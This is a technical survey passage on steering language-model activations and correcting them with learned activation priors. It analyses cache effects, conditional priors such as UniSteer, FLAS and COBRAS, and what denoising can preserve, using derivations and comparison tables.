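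A separate measure of density would avoid the problem. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a property predictor to guide generation. The activations collapsed toward those for random amino acids and the sequences became repetitive, yet the predictor could still rate them as successes. For solubility, the collapse could even raise the predicted score. They therefore score finished candidates by *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an activation is from the average of natural ones while allowing for correlations between coordinates, and keep only the typical ones. Such a score could also be applied to corrected activations. It would not depend on the denoiser's errors, but it would miss anything that means and covariances don't capture.

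### What carries over to text

The loss of foldability probably doesn't carry over directly to text models, because they generate each token once and don't resample it. But a steered text model usually generates its whole answer under the edit, so only the text of the prompt is unaffected.

Text models also retain edited activations, which the protein loop discards. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, a text model keeps an *attention cache* of vectors called keys and values, which it uses at every layer to process later tokens. After an edit at layer 15, the cached vectors in the layers above come from the edited activation. A correction can therefore influence later tokens through the cache as well as through the choice of words. Errors in the correction persist in the same way, so joint plausibility matters more than in the protein loop.

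The correction's own drift could easily occur in text too, but we can't infer much about its size or direction there from the protein results, especially if masked positions caused much of the drift in proteins.

### Evidence from text models

Editing a text model's activations during generation leaves traces in the cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied a concept vector while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed a fixed first exchange, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. With some prompts, the model could also often identify which of nine concepts they had injected. The words were the same in every case, so this information must have come from the cache.

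Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of the cache from that of the text. They had models write short passages about two zones with meaningless names, and steered toward positive or negative feeling for one zone only. With steering off, the model then chose a zone, either using the original cache or after reprocessing the same text without steering. The steered text influenced the choice by itself, and the edited cache added to that effect. In another test, they generated all the text without steering and edited the activations only while building the cache. The edits still shifted later choices in five of the seven models.

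The trace an edit leaves in the cache doesn't necessarily damage the text. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a small reasoning model at paragraph breaks to reduce needless checking, adding a vector with the same norm as the activation. He then ran 789 of the answers, 1.93 million tokens, through the model with and without the edits. Excluding the tokens right after an edit, 99.1% of tokens had probabilities within about 20% of their unedited values. The edits could affect these tokens only through the cache. In a separate test with the same kind of edit, the steering effect didn't fade between the first paragraph and the fiftieth.

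These findings are compatible, because a cached edit can leave most predictions unchanged and still affect a later choice that depends on the edited passage. Vitenko also edited only a few percent of tokens, and he cites earlier work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that repeated edits compound across layers and tokens, and proposes editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that reconstruction errors can accumulate in methods that replace the whole activation at every step. A denoising correction also replaces the whole activation, so it may have the same problem.

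Damage doesn't always compound, though. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models steered at every token at intermediate strengths sometimes corrected themselves partway through an answer. Steering every token may also be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering briefly at the start, often at a single token, kept much of the effect and did less harm to general abilities. Steering fewer tokens would leave fewer activations to correct.

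None of these experiments used a learned prior to correct the edits. Luo and colleagues came closest to testing whether separately corrected activations are plausible together. They corrected the activations at every ordinary token at once, and Llama 8B's loss barely rose, so any mismatches between the corrections evidently did little to disrupt the later layers. But they used unedited activations from real text, in sequences of at most 128 tokens, and did not have the model continue from its own output.

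The sentiment test gives some evidence that the output is natural, since the corrected text was more predictable to Llama 8B itself at the same level of sentiment. This is more encouraging than the protein result, but the test measures how predictable the words are, not how typical their activations are.

Berg and Kaiser's comparison of caches would also work on text generated with correction. An experimenter could generate long answers with and without correction, match them for concept score, and run the unedited model on the text, rebuilding its cache. A separately trained prior could then score the resulting activations to test whether the text is natural. Comparing the model's predictions from the original and rebuilt caches would show how much the corrected activations still affect those predictions beyond the effect of the words.

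## Conditional priors: telling the correction what to keep or aim for

An unconditional prior learns p(h), the distribution of all the activations in its training set. A conditional prior learns p(h | c), the distribution of activations that occur together with some further information c, such as a description of the behaviour the experimenter wants. Bayes' rule relates the two:

p(h | c) = p(h) × p(c | h) / p(c)

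Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to h removes p(c):

∇log p(h | c) = ∇log p(h) + ∇log p(c | h)

The first term points toward common activations, and the second points toward activations that make c more likely. Tweedie's formula also holds for conditional distributions, so the best conditional denoiser moves a noisy activation in the direction of the sum of the two terms.

The second term matters most for rare concepts. In an earlier example, one activation in 1,000 belonged to a cluster five units from the rest. Suppose an edit moves an activation from 0 to 3, part of the way to that cluster. At t = 0.5, the ideal unconditional sampler sends it back to the common cluster about three times in four. A sampler conditioned on the rare cluster returns 4.8 on average, and would return 4.5 even from the unedited activation at 0. A conditional prior can therefore steer without a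 steering vector.

### What a condition can supply

| Condition | What the correction could keep | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the target behaviour | A rare concept, or several requirements at once | Activations from texts with descriptions attached |
| Original, unedited activation | Details of the prompt that noise would hide | Pairs of activations, one as the condition and a different one as the target |
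| Steering direction and coordinate | The exact size of the edit along v | Unlabelled activations and a set of directions |
| Type or size of the corruption | Lightly edited activations, which need little correction | Unlabelled activations with artificial edits |
| Membership of a class | Whatever the class has in common | Examples of the class |

The steering coordinate is the easiest condition to obtain, because anyone can compute it for any activation and direction. *Constraint-Preserving Tangent Flow (16.5M) for GPT-2 small activations* describes a prior that takes the coordinate and the steering direction v as inputs. It adds noise only at right angles to v, so the coordinate never changes, though the resulting text was slightly worse than with a hard clamp. Another possible condition is the size of the corruption, which indicates how far a denoiser should move the activation. The network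 in *Steering Denoiser* takes a corruption level matched to the steering strength, and it badly damages lightly steered activations if the user leaves that level at its maximum.

Descriptions are the most flexible condition and the most expensive, since somebody has to attach them to the training texts.

### UniSteer: activations that fit a description

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a conditional prior for each of three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. The condition is a sentence such as "Be evil," which a separate, frozen language model turns into vectors. The denoiser is a transformer that attends to these vectors and also receives the layer and the token's position. Training uses the usual flow matching loss.

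The training corpus has about 270,000 examples from several sources. *AxBench* supplies texts about particular concepts, and RECAST supplies responses to instructions that each set several constraints. Other texts show persona traits or come from collections of assistant answers that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Shi and colleagues ran each target model over these texts and recorded activations only from the responses. Where a dataset had labels instead of descriptions, they used short templates to turn the labels into descriptions. If a response had to meet several requirements, they combined them into one sentence.

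This sample is much narrower than the billion web activations used to train the Generative Latent Prior, and training went over it ten times instead of once. "Plausible" here means typical of assistant responses with a given description.

To edit an activation, UniSteer uses *flow inversion*:

1. Start with the unedited activation and a source description. Follow the predicted velocity from noise level 0 up to noise level λ.
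2. Switch to the target description and follow the velocity back down to 0.
3. Put the result into the residual stream at a middle layer.

The strength λ runs from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues number time in the opposite direction, so their τ is 1 − λ. The procedure adds no random noise, so if the two descriptions are the same and the steps are small enough, the second step returns the original activation.

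A simple case shows what this preserves. Suppose that along one direction, activations for the source description are Gaussian with mean a and standard deviation 1, and those for the target description have mean b and the same standard deviation. An ideal network then turns an activation x into

x + (1 − k)(b − a), where k = (1 − λ)/√((1 − λ)² + λ²)

The edit keeps everything particular to x, whereas noising and denoising at t = 0.5 would have kept only 71% of it and added randomness. But the formula also shows that in this case UniSteer just adds a fixed vector, as DiffMean does. It can do better than a fixed vector only where the two distributions differ in spread or shape, or where the network uses the token's position.

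### Guidance, and how far it goes past the description

At λ = 0.5, the edit covers just 29% of the gap between a and b. Shi and colleagues strengthen it with *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique from image generation. During training, they sometimes replace the description with a blank, so the same network also learns the unconditional velocity. When steering, one takes the difference between the two velocities and multiplies it by a guidance scale w:

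û_guided = û(blank) + w × (û(c) − û(blank))

At w = 1, this is the conditional prior. A larger w is roughly equivalent to sampling from p(h) × p(c | h)^w, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes activations that fit the description. In the Gaussian example, if the source and unconditional means are both 0, guidance moves the target mean from b to wb, and the edit becomes (1 − k)wb.

Shi and colleagues searched over w for each benchmark. The last column applies the formula to their settings.

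| Benchmark | λ | Guidance scales tried | Shift, in multiples of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAST | 0.1 | 5 to 30 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5 | 5 to 25 | 1.5 to 7.3 |
| Persona | 0.5 | 8 to 30 | 2.3 to 8.8 |
| *AxBench* | 0.6 | 50 to 70 | 22 to 31 |

A multiple above 1 takes the average activation past the average for the described behaviour. These figures are rough, because real activations aren't Gaussian and the multiples would be larger in directions where activations vary little. Still, a sampler at w = 50 no longer draws from p(h | c), so calling its output plausible given the description requires separate evidence. The paper lacks measurements that could provide it, such as typicality under an independent prior. The large scales may also mean that the network learned only a small difference between the description and the blank, in which case multiplying that difference by 50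 might not move the activation very far.

### Where UniSteer wins and where it doesn't

The persona test covers the same three traits as that of Luo and colleagues, on the same scale of 0 to 100. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored by the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. RECAST counts responses that satisfy every constraint a program can check. The alternatives are DiffMean, RepE (which extracts a main direction from contrasting activations), LoReFT (a small trained edit), ODESteer (a multi-step edit) and no steering. Each cell gives UniSteer's score, followed by that of the best alternative.

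| Benchmark | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 72.0; DiffMean 67.3 | 77.7; LoReFT 54.7 | 81.8; DiffMean 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.0; ODESteer 72.5 | 71.4; LoReFT 73.9 | 90.8; ODESteer 87.7 |
| *AxBench* (0 to 2) | 0.36; LoReFT 0.42 | 0.74; LoReFT 0.56 | 0.68; LoReFT 0.60 |
| RECAST, 5 constraints | 14.7; RepE 14.5 | 12.9; ODESteer 13.7 | 21.5; no steering 21.5 |
| RECAST, 10 constraints | 6.8; DiffMean and RepE 5.8 | 6.6; DiffMean 5.2 | 13.1; RepE 11.5 |

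UniSteer comes first in ten of the fifteen cells and ties in one. This is a good result given that it uses one network per language model, while the other methods need a new direction or module for each trait, concept or type of constraint.

Some of the margins are small, and the *AxBench* test used only ten concepts with ten instructions each. The persona score averages only answers that scored above 40 out of 100 for coherence. Answers below that threshold don't lower the average, so it can't show whether UniSteer damages text less than DiffMean does. On Qwen 7B with five constraints, Shi and colleagues found no consistent improvement at any guidance scale. They suggest that editing disturbs a model that already follows its instructions.

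Shi and colleagues don't include a prompting baseline, even though the method's input is a sentence, such as "Be concise and harmless", that an experimenter could put in the prompt instead. (In the RECAST test, the prompts already contained the constraints.) They also don't compare the method with DiffMean followed by an unconditional correction, so the results don't show how much the condition adds to what the Generative Latent Prior can do. They say that they haven't tested long answers, multi-turn conversations or complex reasoning.

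### A map trained to produce an effect

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, built a method called FLAS that looks very similar. It too takes a description c, computes a velocity and follows it in Euler steps:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) × v(h_k, kT/N, c)

Here h_0 is the unedited activation, N is the number of steps (usually three) and T sets the strength of the edit. The network is a single transformer block that attends to the description and to the activations of earlier tokens. But the path starts from an unedited activation, not from noise, and the training signal is different. Jin and colleagues insert the final vector h_N into the language model and minimise

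L = −Σ log p(y_i | earlier tokens, prompt, h_N)

where y is a response that shows the concept. They add a penalty when the velocities for different concepts point the same way.

This loss does not measure whether activations are natural. Two values of h_N that give the response the same probability get the same loss, even if one is ordinary and the other is unlike anything the model has computed. The method could therefore use the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe, and training would reward this if it produced the right text.

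A flow matching network can't be indifferent in this way, because its velocity encodes a density. In the notation of the Generative Latent Prior, an ideal network satisfies

∇log p_t(z | c) = −(z + (1 − t) × û(z, t, c))/t

so anyone who has the velocity can compute which way activations become more probable, and can score how typical an activation is. FLAS's velocity has no such interpretation. It describes a route from h to a vector that works. One could calculate how the route changes the distribution of the activations that enter it, but this would give the distribution of steered activations, and whether those are plausible is the very thing in question.

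Training for the effect gives good results when only the text is judged. On 100 concepts that were absent from training, FLAS had a harmonic mean of 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting and 0.608 for HyperSteer, a network that produces a steering vector from a description. On the 9B model, the scores were 1.113, 1.091 and 0.934, and the gap of 0.022 between FLAS and prompting may well be noise. UniSteer's *AxBench* scores come from other models and other concepts, so they can't be compared with these. FLAS also held up at high strengths where DiffMean collapsed. This is unsurprising, because training involved the later layers and the loss rewarded fluent target responses. An activation prior is trained only on activations, with no signal about the text that follows.

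Jin and colleagues found that the learned paths for all concepts start in a similar direction and then bend toward separate regions. They take this as a sign that common assumptions about the geometry of activation space are incomplete. The evidence for that is thin, because only the endpoint of each path enters the language model, and the loss doesn't constrain the points in between. Training with a single step lowered the score to 0.837, but it also meant applying the network once instead of three times, so the reduced computation could explain the drop.

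The two approaches could be combined by using FLAS to produce the edit and a separately trained activation prior to measure how plausible the result is. If the edited activations were very unusual but the text stayed fluent, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that leaving the manifold causes the damage.

### Desired, undesired and benign classes

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBRAS, a method that conditions on class membership. It needs one set of activations from inputs that show the desired behaviour and one from inputs that show the undesired behaviour. COBRAS rescales every activation to length 1 before the edit and restores the original length afterwards. The rescaling discards little, because the lengths at a given layer varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around their mean in the four models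 studied.

COBRAS then fits a *Schrödinger bridge*, the distribution of random paths that carries one population to the other while departing as little as possible from undirected random motion. To do this, it uses a table with a row for each undesired sample and a column for each desired one. The entries start out larger for closer pairs, and the Sinkhorn algorithm rescales rows and columns until every sample has its proper share of the total. The rescaling factors become weights on the samples. COBRAS steers each activation x in a direction that depends on x. It averages the directions from x to the desired samples, giving more weight to samples near x, and subtracts the same kind of average for the undesired samples.

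In the limit, this direction is the gradient of log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the desired and undesired activations. By Bayes' rule, this equals the gradient of the log-odds that x belongs to the desired class. It corresponds to the second term of the conditional score, ∇log p(c | h), without the first term, which pulls toward common activations. If the two classes are Gaussian with means m₊ and m₋ and the same standard deviation s in every direction, the gradient is (m₊ − m₋)/s² everywhere. It therefore keeps pushing x in the same direction no matter how far x has gone past m₊, whereas the gradient of log p₊ alone would point back toward m₊.

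COBRAS controls the size of the push differently. It weakens the edit when x already points along the difference between the class means, and it also uses a *support gate*. For each prompt, the gate computes a weighted measure of closeness to the undesired samples, multiplies it by the same measure for the desired samples, and compares the product with those of ordinary prompts from the same task. If the product is unusually low, the gate weakens the edit or switches it off. The gate checks whether the samples give any guidance about this prompt. It tests the plausibility of the input rather than the result, so it can't detect a bad edit to a familiar prompt.

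Dalili and colleagues built the gate because several strong steering methods improved TruthfulQA scores while worsening performance on general knowledge and arithmetic. They tested COBRAS on four models, with tasks in helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification. They report that it beat earlier methods in nearly all model-task combinations and largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks.

*MANATEE* (2026) defends against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and learns from only one class of examples, benign inputs. It learns the score function of the hidden states these inputs produce, then uses diffusion to move anomalous states toward benign ones. The paper reports cutting successful attacks by "up to 100% on certain datasets", which is a best case and not an average, while preserving performance on benign inputs.

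A benign prior is formally p(h | c) for a single fixed c, and "plausible" means "like the benign set". The Generative Latent Prior, a general prior, helped express an evil persona, while a benign prior would remove the same activations as damage. A benign prior may also treat a harmless but unusual request as an anomaly if the benign set has nothing similar.

### The original activation as the condition

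Luo and colleagues suggested conditioning the Generative Latent Prior on the clean activation. No one seems to have published that version, but the search for one was limited.

Training the network to recover a clean activation h from a noisy copy, with the same h as the condition, would fail. The network can ignore the noisy copy and predict a velocity of (z_t − h)/t, which makes the loss exactly zero. Given a steered activation, it would then return h and erase the edit. Withholding only the steering coordinate from the condition wouldn't help much, because the network would copy all the other components, and the result would be close to a hard clamp.

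The target therefore has to differ from the condition. Suitable pairs could come from running the model over the same response twice, once after a plain prompt and once after a prompt with an instruction to show the behaviour. The first activation would be the condition and the second the target. Both are reachable, and neither would need labelling by hand. The counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues also steers toward natural activations with the desired properties, but it targets their average instead of learning a distribution. A prior trained on these prompted pairs would come closer than any existing one to modelling what is plausible in context, at least for behaviours that a prompt can bring about.

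UniSteer and FLAS already avoid some of the information loss, since both start from the clean activation and add no noise. But in both, the network only receives the current point on the path, so once the path moves away from the original activation, the network no longer has that activation as input.

### Ignored descriptions, wrong labels and missing combinations

A network can reach a low loss while almost ignoring its condition, so training on activations does little to make it use the condition. If the condition is a description whose only effect is to shift ten of 4,096 coordinates by half a standard deviation, ignoring it would raise the flow matching loss by about 0.0005 per coordinate. For comparison, the largest Llama 1B prior had a loss of around 0.76.

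Without the penalty on similar velocities, Jin and colleagues' network tended to collapse early in training toward one direction for all concepts. Removing the penalty lowered the harmonic mean from 1.015 to 0.932, and at twice the usual strength the fluency score fell to about 0.2, compared with 0.85 for the full method. The finished network does use the description, since disabling the attention to it left a score of 0.109.

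UniSteer's *AxBench* scores show that the description has some effect, since the unedited models scored 0.00. Shi and colleagues also looked at constraints on how a response should begin. Edits at the first tokens aligned with the DiffMean direction for this kind of constraint much more than edits in the middle or at the end, which suggests that the network combines the description with the token's position.

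The network can also serve as a classifier. The method inverts an activation and regenerates it under the same description, once for "toxic" and once for "non-toxic", and picks the description with the smaller reconstruction error. This classified 80% to 85% of texts correctly, as well as or better than the alternatives. An exact solver would give zero error for every description, because regeneration would retrace the inversion, so the method must be relying on the numerical error of a few Euler steps. The result shows that the velocity depends on the description, but the reconstruction error doesn't measure how probable the activation is. A more direct check would be to steer with an unrelated description of similar length and measure how much of the effect remains.

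Wrong labels are harder to rule out, because the labels describe whole responses while the prior models single tokens. If a response is evil, the activation for every "the" and every comma in it gets the condition "Be evil." In general, if a fraction q of the activations with a given label lack the property, an ideal network learns

(1 − q) × p(h | property present) + q × p(h | property absent)

and treats activations without the property as perfectly plausible. A high guidance scale may partly compensate by exaggerating what remains of the difference, at the cost described above. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report what happens when some of the training labels are deliberately wrong, which would be a cheap experiment.

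The last worry is about descriptions that match no training example. New single concepts seem manageable if training covers enough others. FLAS's score on Gemma 2 2B fell only from 1.025 for familiar concepts to 1.015 for new ones. Its score on new concepts kept rising as the number of training concepts grew from 9 to about 16,000, and passed prompting's score somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. UniSteer's results are weaker evidence on this question, because Shi and colleagues chose its training data to cover every family of attributes in the benchmarks.

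The number of possible combinations of constraints grows much faster than any dataset can. Twenty kinds of constraint allow 184,756 different sets of ten, even without counting variations in the details of each constraint. UniSteer's best result with up to ten constraints was 13.1%, up from 10.4% without steering, so about seven in eight responses still broke at least one. Its training data included combinations from the same dataset, so this tests new examples more than new kinds of combination. Jin and colleagues leave steering toward several concepts at once to future work. If two requirements contradict each other or never occur together, there is no data for estimating p(h | c), but the network will still return an activation. A typicality score computed under the same description would also be a guess.

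## What a correction can be guaranteed to preserve

A correction changes nearly every activation it receives, so an experimenter needs to know what will survive. They might want to preserve:

- *The steering coordinate*, which is the size of the component along v.
- *The behaviour* that the coordinate stands for, such as a positive tone.
- *The rest of the original activation*, which carries what the model has worked out about the prompt.
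- *The norm*, or total length.
- *Predictions on unrelated matters.* Steering toward a positive tone shouldn't change which city the model names as the capital of France.
- *Unedited activations.* If there was no edit, the correction should change nothing.

Luo and colleagues say their correction preserves the meaning of an edited activation, but the algorithm never checks the steering coordinate or anything else against the input.

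### Goals that conflict

Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to v, and the experimenter wants a steering coordinate of 6.

| What stays fixed | Coordinate | Length of the rest | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate and rest (hard clamp) | 6 | 10 | 11.7 |
| Norm, by rescaling the clamped activation | 5.1 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Coordinate and norm | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The second row follows the practice of Eshraghi and colleagues. Rescaling weakens the edit and the original content by the same factor. Keeping the coordinate at 6 and the norm at 10 requires shrinking the rest of the vector to length √(10² − 6²) = 8. If the requested coordinate were 12, no vector of length 10 could have it.

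Preserving the coordinate doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. In the toy network of Grant and colleagues, let v be the direction between the two class means. The two natural class A activations and their midpoint all have the same coordinate along v, but the network doesn't classify the midpoint as A.

A correction that receives only an activation vector has to treat it the same way in the text that produced it and in a text where it doesn't belong. Leaving unedited activations unchanged can therefore conflict with making activations plausible in context.

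### How far SDEdit can move its input

Meng and colleagues give a formal bound on the distance between the input x of their image editor and its output F(x). With probability at least 1 − η,

‖x − F(x)‖² ≤ σ²(Cσ² + d + 2√(−d log η) − 2 log η)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, d is the number of dimensions, and C is an upper limit on the squared length of the network's score estimate across all inputs and noise levels.

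For Llama 8B, d is 4,096, and t = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 1. With η = 0.05, the terms that don't involve C alone allow a distance of 65.8 in standardised coordinates, where a typical activation has a norm of about 64. C can't be small if the score is accurate, because any smooth density whose coordinates have variance 1 has an average squared score of at least d. Setting C to 4,096 raises the allowed distance to 91.8. Two unrelated activations are typically about 90.5 apart, so the bound doesn't rule out a correction that replaces every activation with a random natural one.

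The main problem is the term dσ². An edit lies along one direction, and its size doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, but the noise adds up over all of them. The bound also limits only the size of the total change, not its direction. Noise with σ = 1 usually moves an activation by about 1 along v, but the bound would allow the whole change of 91.8 to be along v.

The bound as stated is also too small. The proof measures the distance from the noisy copy instead of the original input, so it leaves out the noise added at the start. It also drops a cross term when it squares a sum. Suppose the network's score estimate is always zero, which satisfies the assumption with C = 0. The sampler then adds noise at the start and the same total amount again during its steps, so the expected squared distance is 2dσ², or 8,192. The stated bound allows only about 4,324. Counting both amounts of noise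 and using the triangle inequality gives a bound that does hold:

‖x − F(x)‖ ≤ √C × σ² + √2 × σ × √(d + 2√(−d log η) − 2 log η)

With the same numbers, this allows a distance of 157. Luo and colleagues use a deterministic sampler that adds noise only at the start, for which the same reasoning gives a distance of 98.

If natural activations lie on a surface, as in the manifold picture that motivates the correction, even these figures are too optimistic. Near the surface, the exact score is roughly the distance from the surface divided by σ² in size, which grows without limit as the noise vanishes. The bound assumes that a finite C covers every noise level, but in this case none does.

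### What the noise erases

The noise limits what any correction can preserve, no matter how good the denoiser is. This limit follows from standard results, not from experiments on activations.

Take two standardised activations, x and x + δ. Mixing them with noise at level t turns them into two Gaussian clouds, with means (1 − t)x and (1 − t)(x + δ) and variance t² in every direction. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how easily one can tell samples of one distribution from samples of another, and it is zero if the two are identical. For Gaussians with equal variance, it is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, a formula that *CLIPure* (2025) applies in a defence for image classifiers. Here it gives

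KL = (1 − t)²‖δ‖²/(2t²)

No later step can increase this. Let z be the noisy vector and y the denoiser's output. The chain rule splits the divergence of the pair (z, y) in two ways:

- The divergence of z, plus that of y given z. The second part is zero, because the denoiser treats a given z the same way wherever it came from.
- The divergence of y, plus that of z given y. The second part can't be negative.

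The divergence of y is therefore at most that of z. *LoRID* (2024), another defence for image classifiers, uses the same argument to show that a shared noising step can't raise the divergence. The argument also applies to the later layers of the language model, which receive only what the denoiser returns.

The table gives the limit in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The percentages show how often an ideal observer of the output could tell which of two equally likely inputs produced it.

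| Size of the difference ‖δ‖ | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 (66%) | 0.02 (54%) | 0.001 (51%) |
| 2 | 32 (over 99.9%) | 2 (84%) | 0.13 (60%) |
| 10 | 800 (over 99.9%) | 50 (over 99.9%) | 3.1 (89%) |

At t = 0.5, the noise nearly erases a detail of size 0.2, so recovering it is barely more reliable than guessing at random, which is right half the time. A difference of size 10 may survive, but this isn't guaranteed, because the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, a denoiser that returned the same vector for every input would preserve no differences.

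The model may also be unable to use the information that survives. An exact deterministic sampler is a one-to-one map, so it loses no information after the noising step. But it can still shrink an edit and the noise around it by the same factor, as in the narrow direction of the earlier Gaussian example. An ideal observer could allow for the shrinkage, but the later layers have fixed weights and may respond as if the edit were weak.

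The limit applies to one activation at a time. The size of δ is its total length, so a difference of 0.2 in each of 4,096 coordinates has length 12.8 and survives easily. Information that many tokens share can also survive, because the correction adds independent noise to each token's activation. A hundred copies of the detail of length 0.2 give 2 nats at t = 0.5, if the later layers can combine them. The limit doesn't apply to Shi and colleagues' method, because flow inversion adds no noise.

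Where noise has erased a detail, the denoiser fills in a plausible one. *Critical windows* (2024) studies the noise levels at which image generators settle discrete features, and predicts that similar alternatives get mixed up first. With increasing noise, an orange car should turn red or yellow before it turns purple. By analogy, noise that leaves the topic of travel intact might still turn an activation for one French city into one for another, and the model would then name the wrong city even though the activation looked ordinary.

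Erasing fine details helps when those details are unwanted. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which removes small perturbations that an attacker has added to an image to fool a classifier. A moderate amount of noise can hide the perturbation without hiding the content of the picture, which is much larger. With strong steering, the edit may be as large as the activation itself, while the details of the prompt may be small, so those details disappear at much lower noise levels than the unnatural part of the edit does.

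### Plausibility and memory fall together

More noise does make the output more plausible, at least in theory. Let p be the distribution of natural activations and q that of edited ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noising. If the prior and the solver are exact, the deterministic sampler carries p_t back to p. A one-to-one map doesn't change the KL divergence, so

KL(output ‖ p) = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

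With an exact stochastic sampler, the output's divergence is at most this large. The right-hand side can't rise with t, because raising t only adds noise to both distributions. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* proves the same decline for clean and attacked images. At t = 1 both distributions are pure noise, so the divergence is zero and nothing of the edit remains.

The two directions from the earlier Gaussian example show the downside of this. Suppose steering adds 3 to every natural activation along one of them. The last column gives the information limit for the edit itself, which is the same for both directions.

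| Noise level t | Output's divergence from natural, narrow direction (spread 0.1) | Output's divergence from natural, wide direction (spread 2) | Limit on memory of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 1.1 | None |
| 0.2 | 62 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

In the narrow direction, the second and fourth columns nearly agree once there is enough noise to have an effect. The edit is recognisable in that direction only because it is unnatural, so no value of t can both preserve it and make the output natural. In the wide direction, the output at t = 0.5 is close to natural, although up to 4.5 nats of information about the edit remain.

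The expression that limits memory also gives a general guarantee of plausibility. If steering adds the same δ to every natural activation, the output's KL divergence from p is at most (1 − t)²‖δ‖²/(2t²), because averaging over activations can't increase it. This bound guarantees an ordinary output only at noise levels that nearly erase the edit. For an edit of length 64 at t = 0.5, the bound is 2,048 nats, which is too large to guarantee much.

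A correction loses information whatever denoiser is used, but it is guaranteed to make an activation more plausible only if the prior and the solver are both exact. With a badly trained prior, the correction will still erase fine details, but it may return an activation no more plausible than the one it received.

### Fixing the steering coordinate exactly

An experimenter who doesn't want the correction to weaken the edit can force the steering coordinate to a chosen value c. The simplest way is to restore it after denoising. If y is the denoised activation and v has length 1, the output is

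y + (c − ⟨y, v⟩)v

This is a hard clamp applied to y. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the clamp as h + αv − uuᵀh, where u is v rescaled to length 1. The resulting coordinate along u is α‖v‖, so it equals α only if v has length 1.

A second way is to reset the coordinate at every step. Meng and colleagues do this for parts of an image that the user wants to keep. Before each denoising step, they replace those pixels with the original ones plus noise at the current noise level. The network therefore receives an image that is equally noisy everywhere, and the protected pixels return to their original values as the noise vanishes. For an activation, one would reset the component along v in the same way.

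A third way to preserve the coordinate along v is to remove the component of the velocity that would change it. *Constraint-Preserving Tangent Flow (16.5M) for GPT-2 small activations* does this in both training and use, and the coordinate moved by less than a millionth on average. Doing it in training matters because an ordinary prior is trained on vectors with noise in every direction, so a noisy vector with a clean coordinate along v is outside its training distribution.

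Standardisation makes the third method easy to get wrong. *Learned activation priors for steering GPT-2 small*, which includes the tangent flow, standardises activations as x = (h − μ)/σ. In this formula, σ is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations, not the noise. Since h = μ + σ⊙x, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry,

⟨h, v⟩ = ⟨μ, v⟩ + ⟨x, σ⊙v⟩

To keep the coordinate of h fixed, one must therefore remove the velocity's component along w = σ⊙v:

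û − (⟨û, w⟩/‖w‖²)w

Using v instead of w would let the coordinate drift. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 and v = (1, 1)/√2, the standardised step (1, −1) is perpendicular to v. But it moves the original activation by (1, −3) and lowers the coordinate by 1.41. (The steering vector itself becomes v/σ in standardised coordinates, so the direction of the edit and the direction of the constraint usually differ.)

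The three methods hold the same number fixed but produce different activations. Suppose two coordinates, a and b, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Natural activations with a = 3 then have b around 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The experimenter clamps a to 3 when b is 0. The table shows what ideal deterministic samplers return on average at t = 0.5, and how far b is from the value expected given a.

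| Method | a | b | Distance of b from its expected value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clamp only | 3 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Clamp, then denoise freely | 1.67 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Clamp, denoise freely, restore a | 3 | 0.76 | 4.4 |
| Clamp, denoise b with a held fixed | 3 | 1.62 | 2.5 |

Free denoising gives the most natural combination but loses nearly half the edit. Restoring a afterwards recovers the edit but leaves b adjusted to the lower value of a. A prior trained for the constraint does better than this because it moves b toward values that suit a = 3. Even in this case, which is the best one for such a prior, the sampler ends 2.5 standard deviations from what is normal.

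Keeping the steering coordinate constant still doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because most transformers rescale each layer's input to a standard length. If the coordinate is 5 and the rest of the activation has length 10, v accounts for 0.45 of the total length after rescaling. If the correction shrinks the rest to 5, that share rises to 0.71, so later layers receive a much stronger signal along v although the coordinate hasn't changed. The rest of the activation can also carry information that reverses or cancels the intended behaviour.

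Similar tricks can guarantee other items on the list. If F is the correction, an experimenter could run it on both the original activation h and the edited activation h', using the same noise vector, and return

h + F(h') − F(h)

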